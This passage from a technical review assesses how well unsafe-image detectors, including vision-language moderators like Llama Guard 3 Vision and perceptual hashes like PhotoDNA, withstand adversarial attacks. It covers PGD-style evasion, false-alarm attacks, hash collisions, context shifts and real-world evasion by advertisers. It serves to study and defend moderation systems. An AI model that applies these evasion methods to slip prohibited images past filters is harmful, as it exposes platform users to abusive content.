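LLaVA and InstructBLIP kept 47% to 71% of their correct answers under PGD, but the DeepFool results cast doubt on whether they are far more robust than the conventional detectors. PGD did more damage than DeepFool to all five conventional detectors, but much less to both vision-language models. InstructBLIP kept 47.2% of its correct answers on web pictures under PGD and only 16.3% under DeepFool. Harmful changes within the permitted limit therefore existed for many pictures on which PGD found none. The DeepFool figures are tighter upper bounds on the two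 models' robustness, and a better attack could lower them further.

One likely reason is that PGD stopped too early. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried to force exact sentences from LLaVA at 2/255, a slightly smaller bound, only 59.3% of attempts succeeded after they cut the attack from 10,000 steps to 500. Qu and colleagues used only 100. Changing a verdict from unsafe to safe should be easier than forcing a whole sentence, so 100 steps may be more effective in their test, but they don't report results for longer runs. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) also used a long attack, with 5,000 steps at 4/255. It succeeded against LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder but failed against the versions with robust encoders.

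The attack's goal may also have been poorly matched to the verdict. For a picture that the model classified as safe, the attack raised the probability of the output "unsafe", and the separate language model then determined whether the answer had changed. A vision-language model can express the same verdict in many ways, so the change to the picture that makes one particular output most likely may not be one that alters the verdict. Sorting the answers into classes also gives no useful gradient, so gradient masking remains possible.

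An adaptive evaluation would use an attack whose loss is designed around each model's classification, and run it from several starting points until more steps stopped helping. It would also include an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square Attack, and raise the limit on perturbation size to check that accuracy falls to zero. The four tests in UnsafeBench do none of this. They also combine two kinds of error in one score, unsafe pictures classified as safe and safe pictures flagged as unsafe. This could hide a weakness to the first kind, which matters more because it lets someone upload a prohibited picture.

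### PerspectiveVision

Qu and colleagues also built their own detector, PerspectiveVision. They fine-tuned LLaVA on 80% of the UnsafeBench pictures with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole network. The user lists the prohibited categories in the prompt, and the model answers in a fixed format with a verdict and a category. To make the model follow the list, the researchers included training examples in which an unsafe picture counted as safe because its category was not listed.

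On the remaining 20% of the pictures, PerspectiveVision had an F1 of 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. PerspectiveVision had the advantage of learning from the same collections and annotators. Across six datasets combined, its lead was much smaller, at 0.836 to 0.830. Flagging a picture whenever either Q16 or MultiHeaded flagged it scored 0.823.

The six-dataset score favours detectors that flag many pictures as unsafe. Three of the datasets appear from their descriptions to contain only sexual, self-harm or violent pictures, so a detector that flagged everything would score a perfect 1.0 on them. On generated pictures, where the results are more informative, PerspectiveVision scored 0.790 and GPT-4V 0.665.

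On 500 UnsafeBench pictures that it had classified correctly, it kept 92.6% of its answers under PGD and 93.6% under DeepFool. On AI-generated pictures from another dataset, it kept 88.6% under PGD and 88.4% under DeepFool. Qu and colleagues attribute this high robustness to the variety of generated pictures in the training data.

That explanation is hard to accept without stronger tests, because PerspectiveVision had no adversarial training. Its developers trained it with the ordinary loss on about 8,000 labelled pictures and variants of the prompts. Ordinary training on a far larger collection did not make CLIP robust. If the developers kept LLaVA's usual setup, which keeps the image encoder fixed during fine-tuning, PerspectiveVision also still has the same vulnerable encoder.

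The fixed answer format may also explain the score. Qu and colleagues used the same attack setup as for the original LLaVA. If the attack still aimed for the bare output "unsafe", it had to force a form of answer that the fine-tuned model had learned never to give, which is harder than changing the verdict inside the usual format. Fine-tuning may also have made the model more certain of its answers, so that 100 steps were no longer enough. Either effect would raise the score without making the model much harder to fool, and only an attack designed for PerspectiveVision could rule them out. Until someone runs one, 92.6% should be treated as a loose upper bound on the model's robustness.

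### Later tests of vision-language moderators

Meta attacked its own moderation model and found it much less robust. Llama Guard 3 Vision is the 11-billion-weight Llama 3.2 vision model, fine-tuned to check conversations that include a picture. It looks for 13 kinds of hazard and can check either the user's prompt (picture and text together) or another AI model's reply. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, used full access to the model to run PGD on the pictures in 100 harmful conversations. The table shows how many of these conversations the model wrongly classified as safe.

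| ℓ∞ bound | Checking the prompt | Checking the reply |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| 255/255 | 82% | 27% |

At 8/255, the share of harmful prompts that the model caught fell from 79% to 30%. At 255/255, where the attacker can replace the whole picture, the model still caught 18%. The attack does not change the text, and some prompts may be recognisably harmful from the text alone.

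Checking the reply was more robust because the model relies mainly on the reply's text, which the attack did not change. Chi and colleagues therefore recommend running both checks and adding adversarial training. Checking replies does not help a service where people upload pictures for others to see, because there is no reply to check.

Chi and colleagues did not test attacks that make safe conversations look unsafe, because they saw little use for them. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, argue that an attacker could spread pictures altered to look unsafe to a moderation service, so that it rejects legitimate requests. They tested Llama Guard 3 Vision and three other vision-language moderators on harmless everyday photographs. The models had flagged almost none of these photographs before the attack.

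The attack had full access to the model and ran for 2,000 steps with a bound of 8/255. It made the moderators flag 92% to 99% of the photographs when it used the same text prompts as the test, and 70% to 81% with new prompts written for each picture. PGD succeeded less often against the vision-language models in UnsafeBench, on 29% to 53% of pictures, but its bound was about a third as large and it ran for a twentieth as many steps. The studies also used different models, so comparing them does not show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

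Even at 16/255, fewer than 4% of the altered photographs worked on a moderator other than the one they were made for. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models' different image encoders. Detectors that share a CLIP encoder may be more vulnerable to each other's adversarial examples, but UnsafeBench did not test this.

Keeping a model private makes gradient attacks harder but does not stop simpler ones. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) reports a black-box audit of three commercial moderation services, in which simple image edits changed some of each service's verdicts from unsafe to safe.

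## Defences tested on unsafe-image detectors

Meta's researchers found that Llama Guard 3 Vision was vulnerable to PGD and recommended adversarial training. Croce and colleagues tested a form of this training on unsafe pictures, using the robust CLIP encoders they also tested on NIGHTS. With a robust encoder, their system still recognised most unsafe pictures under attack, but the attacker had only partial knowledge of the system.

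### Classifying a picture by its nearest neighbour

The system needs an encoder and a pool of 1,500 labelled pictures. Of these, 500 are neutral, 500 are pornographic and 500 belong to a "sexy" buffer class for uncertain cases. It works as follows:

1. The encoder computes an embedding for every picture in the pool.
2. It does the same for a new picture.
3. The new picture takes the class of the pool picture whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to its own.

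No part of the system is trained to recognise unsafe images, so any robustness has to come from the encoder. The main robust encoder, R-CLIP, is a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet with FARE, using ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255.

The attack used a bound of 8/255, twice the training bound, and ran for 200 steps. The attacker knew the encoder and could compute its gradients, but did not know which pictures were in the pool. To disguise an unsafe picture, the attack moved its embedding towards those of 16 other safe pictures. Croce and colleagues consider this grey-box setting realistic, because many services use public encoders such as CLIP but could keep their pools private.

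The table gives the percentage of pictures that received the right class. The attacks on safe pictures tried to make them look unsafe.

| Encoder | Unsafe, clean | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, clean | Safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 91.6 | 4.2 | 89.4 | 1.0 |
| R-CLIP | 92.2 | 75.0 | 88.6 | 50.6 |
| R-CLIP, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 85.0 | 78.8 | 78.4 | 57.1 |
| CLIP trained with TeCoA | 79.0 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 46.6 |
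| LipSim, fine-tuned for robustness | 65.8 | 26.2 | 69.2 | 35.0 |

R-CLIP was about as accurate as ordinary CLIP on clean pictures and far more accurate under attack. About a quarter of the attacked unsafe pictures that it misclassified fell into the buffer class, so a service could still send them to a human reviewer. The rest, 18.6% of all attacked unsafe pictures, passed as safe, compared with 89.0% for ordinary CLIP.

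The 75.0% is probably a loose upper bound on robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the pool, because the attack used was sometimes weak. TeCoA's encoder classified 9.8% of unsafe pictures as safe before the attack and only 8.2% afterwards, but an attacker with full knowledge could achieve at least 9.8% by leaving the pictures unchanged. The attack was designed to raise a picture's average similarity to 16 safe pictures. An unsafe picture needs only one safe nearest neighbour to pass, so a better attack would target a single safe picture.

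A second test used pictures of guns as the unsafe class. R-CLIP recognised 98.0% of them when clean and 92.4% under attack at 8/255, compared with 99.1% and 9.9% for ordinary CLIP. These pictures came from ImageNet's training set, on which R-CLIP was fine-tuned, so the 92.4% may overstate how well it would do on new pictures of guns.

### LAION's detector, alone and combined with R-CLIP

Croce and colleagues also attacked LAION's NSFW detector. LAION trained it on 240,000 pictures and used it to filter about 176 million pictures, or 3%, out of its LAION-5B dataset. Someone who altered unsafe pictures to fool the detector could get them into future versions of the dataset.

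LAION's detector has no buffer class, so the researchers removed that class from the nearest-neighbour systems for this comparison. They used the same grey-box attack at 8/255. Against LAION's detector, the attacker knew the CLIP encoder but not the small network on top of it. The combined system flags a picture as unsafe if either LAION's detector or R-CLIP does.

| System | Unsafe, clean | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, clean | Safe, attacked |
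|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 99.4% | 4.2% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| R-CLIP | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| LAION's detector with R-CLIP | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 9.3% |

When the attacker knew the whole of LAION's detector, the detector's accuracy fell to 0% on both safe and unsafe pictures. The 28.2% therefore came from hiding the small network, and this protection is fragile if the network is public or an attacker can copy it.

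The combined system's 91.0% also depends on this secrecy. The researchers attacked the two parts separately and counted an unsafe picture as caught if either part resisted its own attack. This makes 91.0% a conservative estimate for the grey-box attack, because a real attacker would need a single altered picture that fools both parts, which is at least as hard as fooling each one separately. But 8.2 points of it come from LAION's detector catching pictures that R-CLIP missed. In a white-box attack, LAION's detector would catch none, and the same counting method would give at most R-CLIP's 82.8%. An attacker who also knew the pool could probably reduce that further. Fooling both parts at once might still be harder than fooling R-CLIP alone, but Croce and colleagues did not report a joint white-box attack.

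The combined system also makes more errors on safe pictures. Without an attack, it wrongly flags 10.4% of them, compared with 1.8% for LAION's detector alone. Under attack, it flags 90.7%, because an attacker who wants a false alarm needs to fool only one of the two parts. Croce and colleagues consider the extra errors acceptable when filtering a dataset, where a wrongly flagged picture is left out. The errors matter more for a service that blocks users' uploads.

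### Rebuilding the picture before classifying it

In *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images*, Bethany, Seong and colleagues (2023) tested five existing detectors, four of them commercial services, on 50 sexually explicit pictures. The detectors caught an average of 88% of the unaltered pictures and 44% after a black-box attack prepared on a different network. After the attack, individual detectors caught between 6% and 76%.

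The researchers then built uGuard, a system that hides the unsafe part of a picture and leaves the rest visible, partly to protect moderators and police investigators. It has separate classifiers for sexually explicit pictures, cyberbullying and self-harm, and works in four steps:

1. Separate the picture's fine detail from its smoother content.
2. Rebuild the fine detail from patterns learned on clean pictures, since much of an attacker's change is likely to be there.
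3. Put the two parts back together and classify the result with an adversarially trained network.
4. If the picture is unsafe, cover the regions that most affect the classification and check it again.

The table compares uGuard's accuracy with that of an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same kind of pictures.

| Category | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, AutoAttack | uGuard, clean | uGuard, AutoAttack |
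|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 93.33% | 0% | 90.06% | 84.11% |
| Cyberbullying | 91.14% | 1.87% | 96.02% | 90.73% |
| Self-harm | 94.70% | 5.23% | 90.73% | 86.75% |

These scores would be excellent under an adaptive attack, but Bethany and colleagues report no attack designed to get through the rebuilding step. That step chooses a set of patterns and solves an optimisation problem, both of which can mask gradients. An earlier defence that rebuilt ImageNet pictures failed completely when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested it.

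The test of unknown attacks was also easier than it sounds. AutoAttack, which the researchers treated as unknown, includes Square Attack and versions of PGD, and they had trained the classifiers on examples from PGD, Square Attack and a third method. Another result suggests that they did not tune some attacks well. On sexually explicit pictures, two attacks used separately reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 25.17% and 12.58%, but combining them reduced it only to 59.60%.

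Bethany and colleagues' threat model assumes that the defender knows which types of attack to expect, and they say they can claim only that uGuard is suitable for known attacks. They propose retraining it whenever a new attack succeeds, which would leave the system exposed until someone noticed the attack.

The researchers collected 1,020 sexually explicit and self-harm pictures from websites, and uGuard covered the unsafe parts of 933. This is the source of the paper's headline figure, that uGuard neutralised the threat of 91.47% of adversarial unsafe images found online. The figure does not measure robustness, because the researchers do not show that anyone had altered the pictures to fool a detector. They also used only pictures that uGuard had already detected as unsafe, so the figure leaves out any it missed.

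### Checking the prompt and picture together

*Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (Muneer and Woo, 2025) presents a filter for image generators that checks a user's prompt and the resulting picture together. The filter encodes both with CLIP and uses an attention layer to relate the words to parts of the picture.

The filter was trained and validated on a million pairs of prompts and pictures. Half the pairs were unsafe, including 20,000 with an altered prompt or picture. On prompts written by people, the filter had 92.31% accuracy and caught 92.89% of the unsafe examples.

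The main robustness test used MMA-Diffusion, an attack that alters both the prompt and the picture. With four attempts, it succeeded 80.40% of the time against Stable Diffusion's own filter and 3.78% against the new filter. With one attempt, the figures were 54.20% and 2.22%.

However, Muneer and Woo also used MMA-Diffusion to make the altered training examples, so the test shows that the filter learned to recognise a particular attack. They report no adaptive attack on the filter itself. Four other attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time against the new filter, but they also succeeded less than 10% of the time against the older ones, so these results are weak evidence of an improvement.

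Some results are also hard to interpret. Two attacks succeeded less often with four attempts than with one, which should not happen if an attack counts as successful when any attempt works. The filter also needs a prompt, so a service could not use it in this form on ordinary uploaded photographs.

### Smoothing a harmful-or-harmless verdict

A vision-language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so its answers can't be counted directly as votes for a fixed list of classes. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) get around this by using a second language model to label each answer as harmful or harmless. They keep the text prompt fixed, give the vision-language model many noisy copies of the picture, and compute a radius from the majority label's share of the votes, as in ordinary randomized smoothing.

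The certificate guarantees that no change to the picture with an ℓ2 length below this radius can alter the majority label for that prompt. It does not cover changes to the prompt or guarantee that any single answer is harmless or that the wording stays the same.

The second model may make mistakes. If it mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate e, and it labels a share q of the answers harmless, the true share of harmless answers is

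p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

For example, if q is 0.90 and e is 0.05, p is about 0.94. Whenever q is above 0.5 and e is below 0.5, p is at least as large as q. Seferis and colleagues can therefore use a lower bound on q to compute a valid radius without knowing e.

This depends on the two error rates being equal. Suppose 60% of the answers are harmless and the second model labels all of these correctly, but labels a fifth of the harmful answers harmless. It then labels 68% of all answers harmless. At σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 0.23, when the true share of 60% gives only 0.13. The certificate would still be correct for the second model's labels, but not for whether the answers were really harmless.

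The experiments used LLaVA 1.6 with Gemma 2 as the second model and σ = 0.5. They tested whether LLaVA would keep refusing harmful requests, such as asking how to rob a bank, when an attacker could alter the accompanying picture. The picture could be harmless and unrelated to the request. For at least one request, the method could not certify a refusal because LLaVA mostly gave harmful answers to the noisy copies.

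Using fewer copies makes the method much faster but reduces the radius. On four high-end processors, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and about 38 seconds with 1,000. The average radius with 100 copies was about half that with 10,000. Even with 10,000 copies, the radius cannot exceed about 1.60, which covers a change of only about 1/255 to every colour value of a 224 × 224 picture.

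The same approach could certify a moderation model's decision on an uploaded picture. The fixed prompt would contain the service's policy, and if the model answered only "safe" or "unsafe", no second model would be needed to label its answers. Seferis and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear how well such a model would recognise unsafe content in such noisy images.

### Matching against known images

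Services can also look for copies of pictures already identified as prohibited. A perceptual hash is a short code or list of numbers computed from a picture so that similar pictures have similar hashes. A service compares each upload's hash with a database of hashes of prohibited pictures and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold. This method cannot find new unsafe pictures, so services still need a classifier to detect those.

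*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) reports that nearly all the organisations it surveyed scan uploads with perceptual hashes to find known child sexual abuse material. Most of them use Microsoft's PhotoDNA.

An attacker may want to alter a known picture so that it no longer matches (evasion) or make an unrelated picture match (a collision). *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) describes the hashes then in use as widely vulnerable, although its authors knew of no real attack in over a decade of use.

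More recent studies differ on how serious the problem is, but their results are compatible because they examine different attacks. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found that practical hashes resist evasion fairly well when the attacker has only black-box access and faces realistic limits on distortion and the number of queries. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* reports exact collisions in Apple's NeuralHash and near-collisions in PhotoDNA, and questions whether either is suitable for large-scale scanning of pictures on users' devices.

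### Defences for perceptual hashes

The defences developed for classifiers also work on neural-network hashes. *DINOHash*, which is meant for tracing AI-generated pictures, uses adversarial training. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained hash networks so that a verifier can prove their resistance to small changes, and reported good results at detecting illicit content.

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DualShield, which works with existing hash networks without retraining them. Its first part, smoothing, repeatedly adds fresh noise to both the known picture and the upload, compares their hashes each time, and takes a majority vote. Its second part, hardening, slightly alters the known picture before anyone publishes it, so that later copies match more reliably.

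Sun and colleagues tested DualShield on eight hash networks, including DINOHash and two versions of CertPHash. They used ordinary photographs and AI-generated pictures, not unsafe ones. The white-box attacker knew the hash network, the threshold and the defence. The attacks had ℓ2 bounds of 40, 90 and 180, which are very large. On a 224 × 224 picture, a bound of 40 allows every colour value to change by about 26/255. The table gives averages over all eight networks and all three bounds.

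| Defence | Successful white-box attacks | Successful black-box attacks | Average certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 98.6% | 20.6% | – |
| Smoothing | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 |
| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 |

With both parts, white-box attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time at a bound of 40 and 30.8% at 180. The largest changes also made the pictures look much worse, so an attacker would have to accept a damaged copy.

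Without DualShield, white-box attacks succeeded every time against DINOHash and about 94% of the time against the two CertPHash networks. These results are consistent with CertPHash's proofs, because the two networks' average certified radii were only about 0.30 and 0.13. DualShield's certified radii are just as small compared with the attacks. A radius of 0.3 is less than a hundredth of the smallest attack bound, and covers a change of only 0.2/255 to every value of a 224 × 224 image.

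One of the CertPHash networks also makes the averages look better than they should. In this test, it matched every pair of unrelated pictures, so its 0% rate of successful evasion is meaningless. Without this network, the average for white-box attacks on DualShield is 13.5%. The network's settings in this test may have caused the false matches, since Yang and colleagues reported good results on illicit content.

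DualShield can also make a hash less reliable at matching pictures after ordinary edits. For SSCD, one of the eight networks, the share of edited copies that failed to match rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, mainly because of cropping and rotation. Hardening also visibly changed the texture of some pictures.

The hardening works only if the attacker starts from the altered picture. A photographer or news agency can harden a picture before publishing it, but a service cannot do this for prohibited pictures already in circulation, because people have copies of the originals. Only smoothing is available for those pictures. On its own, smoothing hardly reduced the success rate of black-box attacks, and 43.8% of white-box attacks still succeeded.

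## Whether the assumptions behind classifier defences hold for unsafe images

The argument that defences for image classifiers also protect unsafe-image detectors needs four premises:

1. An unsafe-image detector is a classifier.
2. The attacker makes only small changes to a picture.
3. The correct label is clear.
4. The loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures is bearable.

### Is the detector a classifier?

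The assumption that the defended system is a classifier mostly holds for unsafe-image detectors. A system that labels images "safe" or "unsafe" is a two-class classifier, however it works internally. Randomized smoothing uses only a system's outputs, so it can certify even a combination of several models.

One difference is that someone uploading a prohibited picture benefits only if the detector labels it safe. The most important measure is therefore the share of unsafe pictures that the detector still catches under attack.

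A defender can use this asymmetry. Suppose a smoothed detector flags a picture when at least 10% of its noisy copies look unsafe, instead of at least half. By the same worst-case argument as before, if a share p of the noisy copies of an unsafe picture look unsafe, the detector keeps flagging it for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(0.1))

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 1.28, twice the 0.64 that a majority vote gives. But a safe picture now causes a false alarm even if only a tenth of its noisy copies look unsafe. A detector that flags everything never misses an unsafe picture, so the share caught under attack means little without the false-alarm rate.

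Another difference is that moderation systems often combine several models. *KidsNanny* (2026) presents a two-stage child-safety system that combines an image classifier, object detection, text recognition and a model that reasons about context. Qu and colleagues tested NudeNet as a classifier, but *KidsNanny* describes it as using object detection to locate body parts. Text recognition matters because words can make a harmless-looking picture unsafe. The developers of ShieldGemma 2, Google's image moderation model, explicitly left such pictures out of its scope.

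How much a defence protects a system of several models depends on how the models are combined. If the system flags a picture whenever any model does, an evader has to fool all of them, and a proof that one model will keep flagging the picture holds for the whole system. If a fast model instead selects which pictures go to a slower one, an evader only has to fool the fast model, however robust the slower one is.

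### Does the attacker make only small changes?

The best evidence about real evaders contradicts this premise. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched about 4 million pictures posted in 2018 on two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, for sexual advertisements altered to get past filters.

Such an advertiser has to include a contact, such as a web address or a QR code, and keep some of the sexual content recognisable. Their search relied on both requirements. The program selected pictures with text or codes, cut out the people in them and classified each person separately, so that changes elsewhere in the picture mattered less. On 500 hand-labelled pictures, half of them altered advertisements, it found 85% of the advertisements, and 91% of the pictures it reported were altered advertisements.

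The program reported 4,353 altered pictures. Most of the changes were easy to see. Visible noise was the most common, in 48.9% of the pictures, and 816 pictures combined at least three kinds of change. When the researchers ran four widely used detectors on the altered pictures, the best caught 39.7%, and 35.6% of the pictures got past all four. These figures make the detectors look worse than they were, because the researchers counted a picture only if it had already got past at least one of the four.

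Yuan and colleagues also looked for pictures with almost invisible changes that got past every detector, and found none. The study shows that evaders could succeed without such changes, but it covers one kind of advertiser on two platforms in 2018, so it doesn't rule out their use today.

Google researchers report a similar pattern in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023). They built a test from 22 drastic changes, such as overlays, colour changes and blends with other pictures, which resemble those they had seen people use against Google's image policy classifiers. They applied the changes to ImageNet photographs, grouped the labels into 16 broad classes, and set the strength of each change so that a person could still classify at least 48 of 50 sample pictures.

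Developers may train on 19 of the changes and use the other three only for testing. A model gets credit for a picture only if it classifies it correctly under all three, which imitates an attacker who tries several changes. Adversarial training within a norm bound did not help. Larger models, more pretraining data and some ways of varying the training pictures improved results, especially MixUp, which blends pairs of pictures. Training on the 19 changes also helped, but each added change helped less than the one before.

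Kang and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training gave some protection against fog, snow and warping, so the benefit seems to disappear as changes become more drastic. The Google test may even be too easy, because its changes do not adapt to the model under attack. It also uses everyday objects instead of unsafe images, so the defences could rank differently on a real filter.

### Context shifts

Someone trying to evade a detector may not need to alter a picture at all. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied "context shifts", in which a user of an image generator changes the harmless parts of a scene but keeps the prohibited content. A detector that blocks an image of a nude person in an empty scene may miss one in a busier scene.

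One study used generative models to make 36,000 unsafe pictures with varied contexts and tested detectors on them, including the general models GPT-4o and Gemini. Depending on the detector, 4.1% to 36% of the nude and sexual pictures passed as safe. A language model trained on these failures then rewrote new prompts, which made the resulting pictures up to six times as likely to escape detection. The failures carried over to commercial image and video generators. With DALL-E 3, the chance of getting a prohibited picture rose from zero to more than 50%.

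A newly made unsafe image has no original from which to measure a change, so it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. Two pictures of the same prohibited act in different rooms differ in nearly every pixel, so no useful norm bound contains both. If the detector wrongly labels the new image safe, a robustness certificate guarantees only that it will give the same wrong label to every image within the certified radius.

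Developers could add the missed pictures, with correct labels, to the detector's training data, and an automated search like that of Xie and colleagues could supply many of them. But Stimberg and colleagues found diminishing returns, which suggests that such training may not cover every new context, so developers would have to repeat the search after each round of training.

### Why small changes still matter

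Small changes are also worth defending against. A service can look for signs of heavy alteration, such as unusual noise, but an almost invisible change leaves no such signs. Some evaders also need clean-looking pictures, for instance to sell them or to get them into a training dataset. A detector that fails against changes of 2/255 is also unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom.

Bethany and colleagues state that people who harass others with unsafe images already use adversarial attacks, but the images the researchers collected online do not establish this. Small changes are therefore best seen as something that has been shown to fool detectors and that evaders may exploit, while visible changes are already in everyday use.

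### Hidden models and query limits

A service can keep its detector private and limit how often users can test it. Hiding a model makes attacks harder, but it is not a reliable defence. Few of the photographs that Shi and colleagues altered to trigger false alarms worked on a second moderator. However, the attack that Bethany and colleagues prepared on a different network halved what existing detectors caught, and LAION's detector missed most attacked pictures even with its last part hidden.

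Query limits work best against attacks that improve a picture by trial and error. Square Attack, for example, makes up to 5,000 queries and normally uses the model's scores, while an uploader learns only whether the picture was blocked. If a service closes an account after ten rejected pictures, 5,000 rejected attempts would require 500 accounts.

Such a limit would stop most individuals but not necessarily an organised group. Yuan and colleagues found altered advertisements on 3,552 accounts, 1,676 of them hijacked from ordinary users. In total, 251 accounts posted one picture 4,171 times. Any limit would also have to cover other ways of reaching the same model, such as a paid moderation service.

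Query limits do much less against attacks that need no feedback. An evader can prepare an image using a public model, or make simple edits like those that changed verdicts in Alecci and colleagues' audit of three commercial services. Hiding the model and limiting queries therefore make the most precise attacks harder but do little against the easiest ones.

### Is the correct label clear?

Robust accuracy and certified accuracy both assume that each picture has one correct label. For UnsafeBench, two of the researchers independently labelled each picture as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge, and a third settled disagreements by majority vote. Qu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

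κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Their overall score was 0.47, which they call moderate, with 0.49 for web pictures and 0.46 for AI-generated ones.

A kappa of 0.47 would correspond to agreement on roughly 66% of pictures if the annotators used the labels in the same proportions as the final dataset. Of its 12,932 pictures, 47% were finally labelled safe, 31% unsafe and 22% impossible to judge, and annotators using those proportions would agree on about 37% of pictures by chance. The three annotators were colleagues working from the same written definitions. Qu and colleagues note that people from different cultures may define "unsafe" differently, so a service with users around the world could face more disagreement.

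Disagreement between reviewers also affects robustness guarantees. Suppose a detector has 90% certified accuracy on one reviewer's labels, and a second reviewer disagrees with the first on 20% of the pictures. On the second reviewer's labels, certified accuracy could be as low as 70%, although the detector and its proofs are the same. A guarantee can even make the problem worse by protecting a contested decision against changes that would reasonably alter it, such as covering the part of the picture that caused the dispute.

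Someone who wants to post hateful material can also choose a symbol or joke that reviewers interpret differently. This is easier than altering an image's pixels, and no defence against pixel changes applies to it.

The premise is easier to defend for some content than for the dataset as a whole. Most people can tell an explicit sexual picture from a landscape, and a service can write narrower rules and train its reviewers on them. The kappa of 0.47 also covers the choice of "impossible to judge", so agreement on whether a picture is "safe" or "unsafe" may be higher for the pictures that stayed in the dataset. A service could also add a middle class for uncertain pictures, like the buffer class that Croce and colleagues used, and automate decisions only where the label is fairly clear.

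### Is the loss of accuracy bearable?

*VanillaBench* measures how much clean accuracy robust models lose on datasets where every class is equally common. Unsafe images, however, are usually rare, so a small rise in the false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than there are unsafe images.

If a service received a million pictures, 1,000 of them unsafe, LAION's detector would wrongly flag about 18,000 of the safe ones (1.8%). Combined with the robust encoder R-CLIP, it would wrongly flag about 104,000 (10.4%). If nobody attacked, roughly one in 19 pictures flagged by LAION's detector alone would be unsafe, compared with one in 105 for the combined system.

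The 10.4% is slightly too high to fit Croce and colleagues' other results. R-CLIP alone flags 7.8% of safe pictures, so the two together should flag at most 7.8% + 1.8% = 9.6% of them. Using 9.6% would lower the total to about 96,000, which makes little difference to the comparison.

The benefit of the combined system depends on how many of the unsafe pictures attackers have altered, but the system causes about 86,000 more false alarms in every row of the table. The table uses the results of the grey-box test at ℓ∞ 8/255.

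| Share of unsafe pictures attacked | Caught by LAION's detector | Caught by the combined system | Extra false alarms per extra unsafe picture caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 996 | 998 | about 43,000 |
| 10% | 925 | 989 | about 1,300 |
| 50% | 639 | 954 | about 270 |
| 100% | 282 | 910 | about 140 |

The difference in the first row comes from only one or two test pictures, so it mainly shows that the robust encoder adds almost nothing when nobody attacks. The last row is the most favourable to the defence, but it applies only if every unsafe picture carries a carefully computed change, and Yuan and colleagues found no sign of such changes in practice. The table also leaves out visible alterations and context shifts, and nobody has measured how much R-CLIP helps with either.

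Human reviewers could check the flagged pictures, and small pixel changes would not fool them. If each check took ten seconds, reviewing the pictures flagged among a million uploads would take about 53 hours with LAION's detector and 291 hours with the combined system. A service with ten million uploads a day would need about 364 reviewers working eight-hour shifts for the combined system, compared with 66 for LAION's detector. Without review, the combined system would wrongly block about 860,000 more pictures a day than LAION's detector.

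The false alarms are more acceptable when filtering a training dataset, as Croce and colleagues argue, or where unsafe pictures are more common. If 1% of uploads were unsafe instead of 0.1%, and attackers had altered all of them, there would be about 14 false alarms for each extra unsafe picture caught, instead of 140. But the test compared pornography with neutral pictures and left out the "sexy" buffer class. Real uploads include swimwear, art and medical pictures, so the false-alarm rate could well be higher.

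A service could use a second model to clear false alarms before they reach a reviewer. That model would also have to be robust, because an altered picture that R-CLIP flagged would still get through if the second model cleared it.
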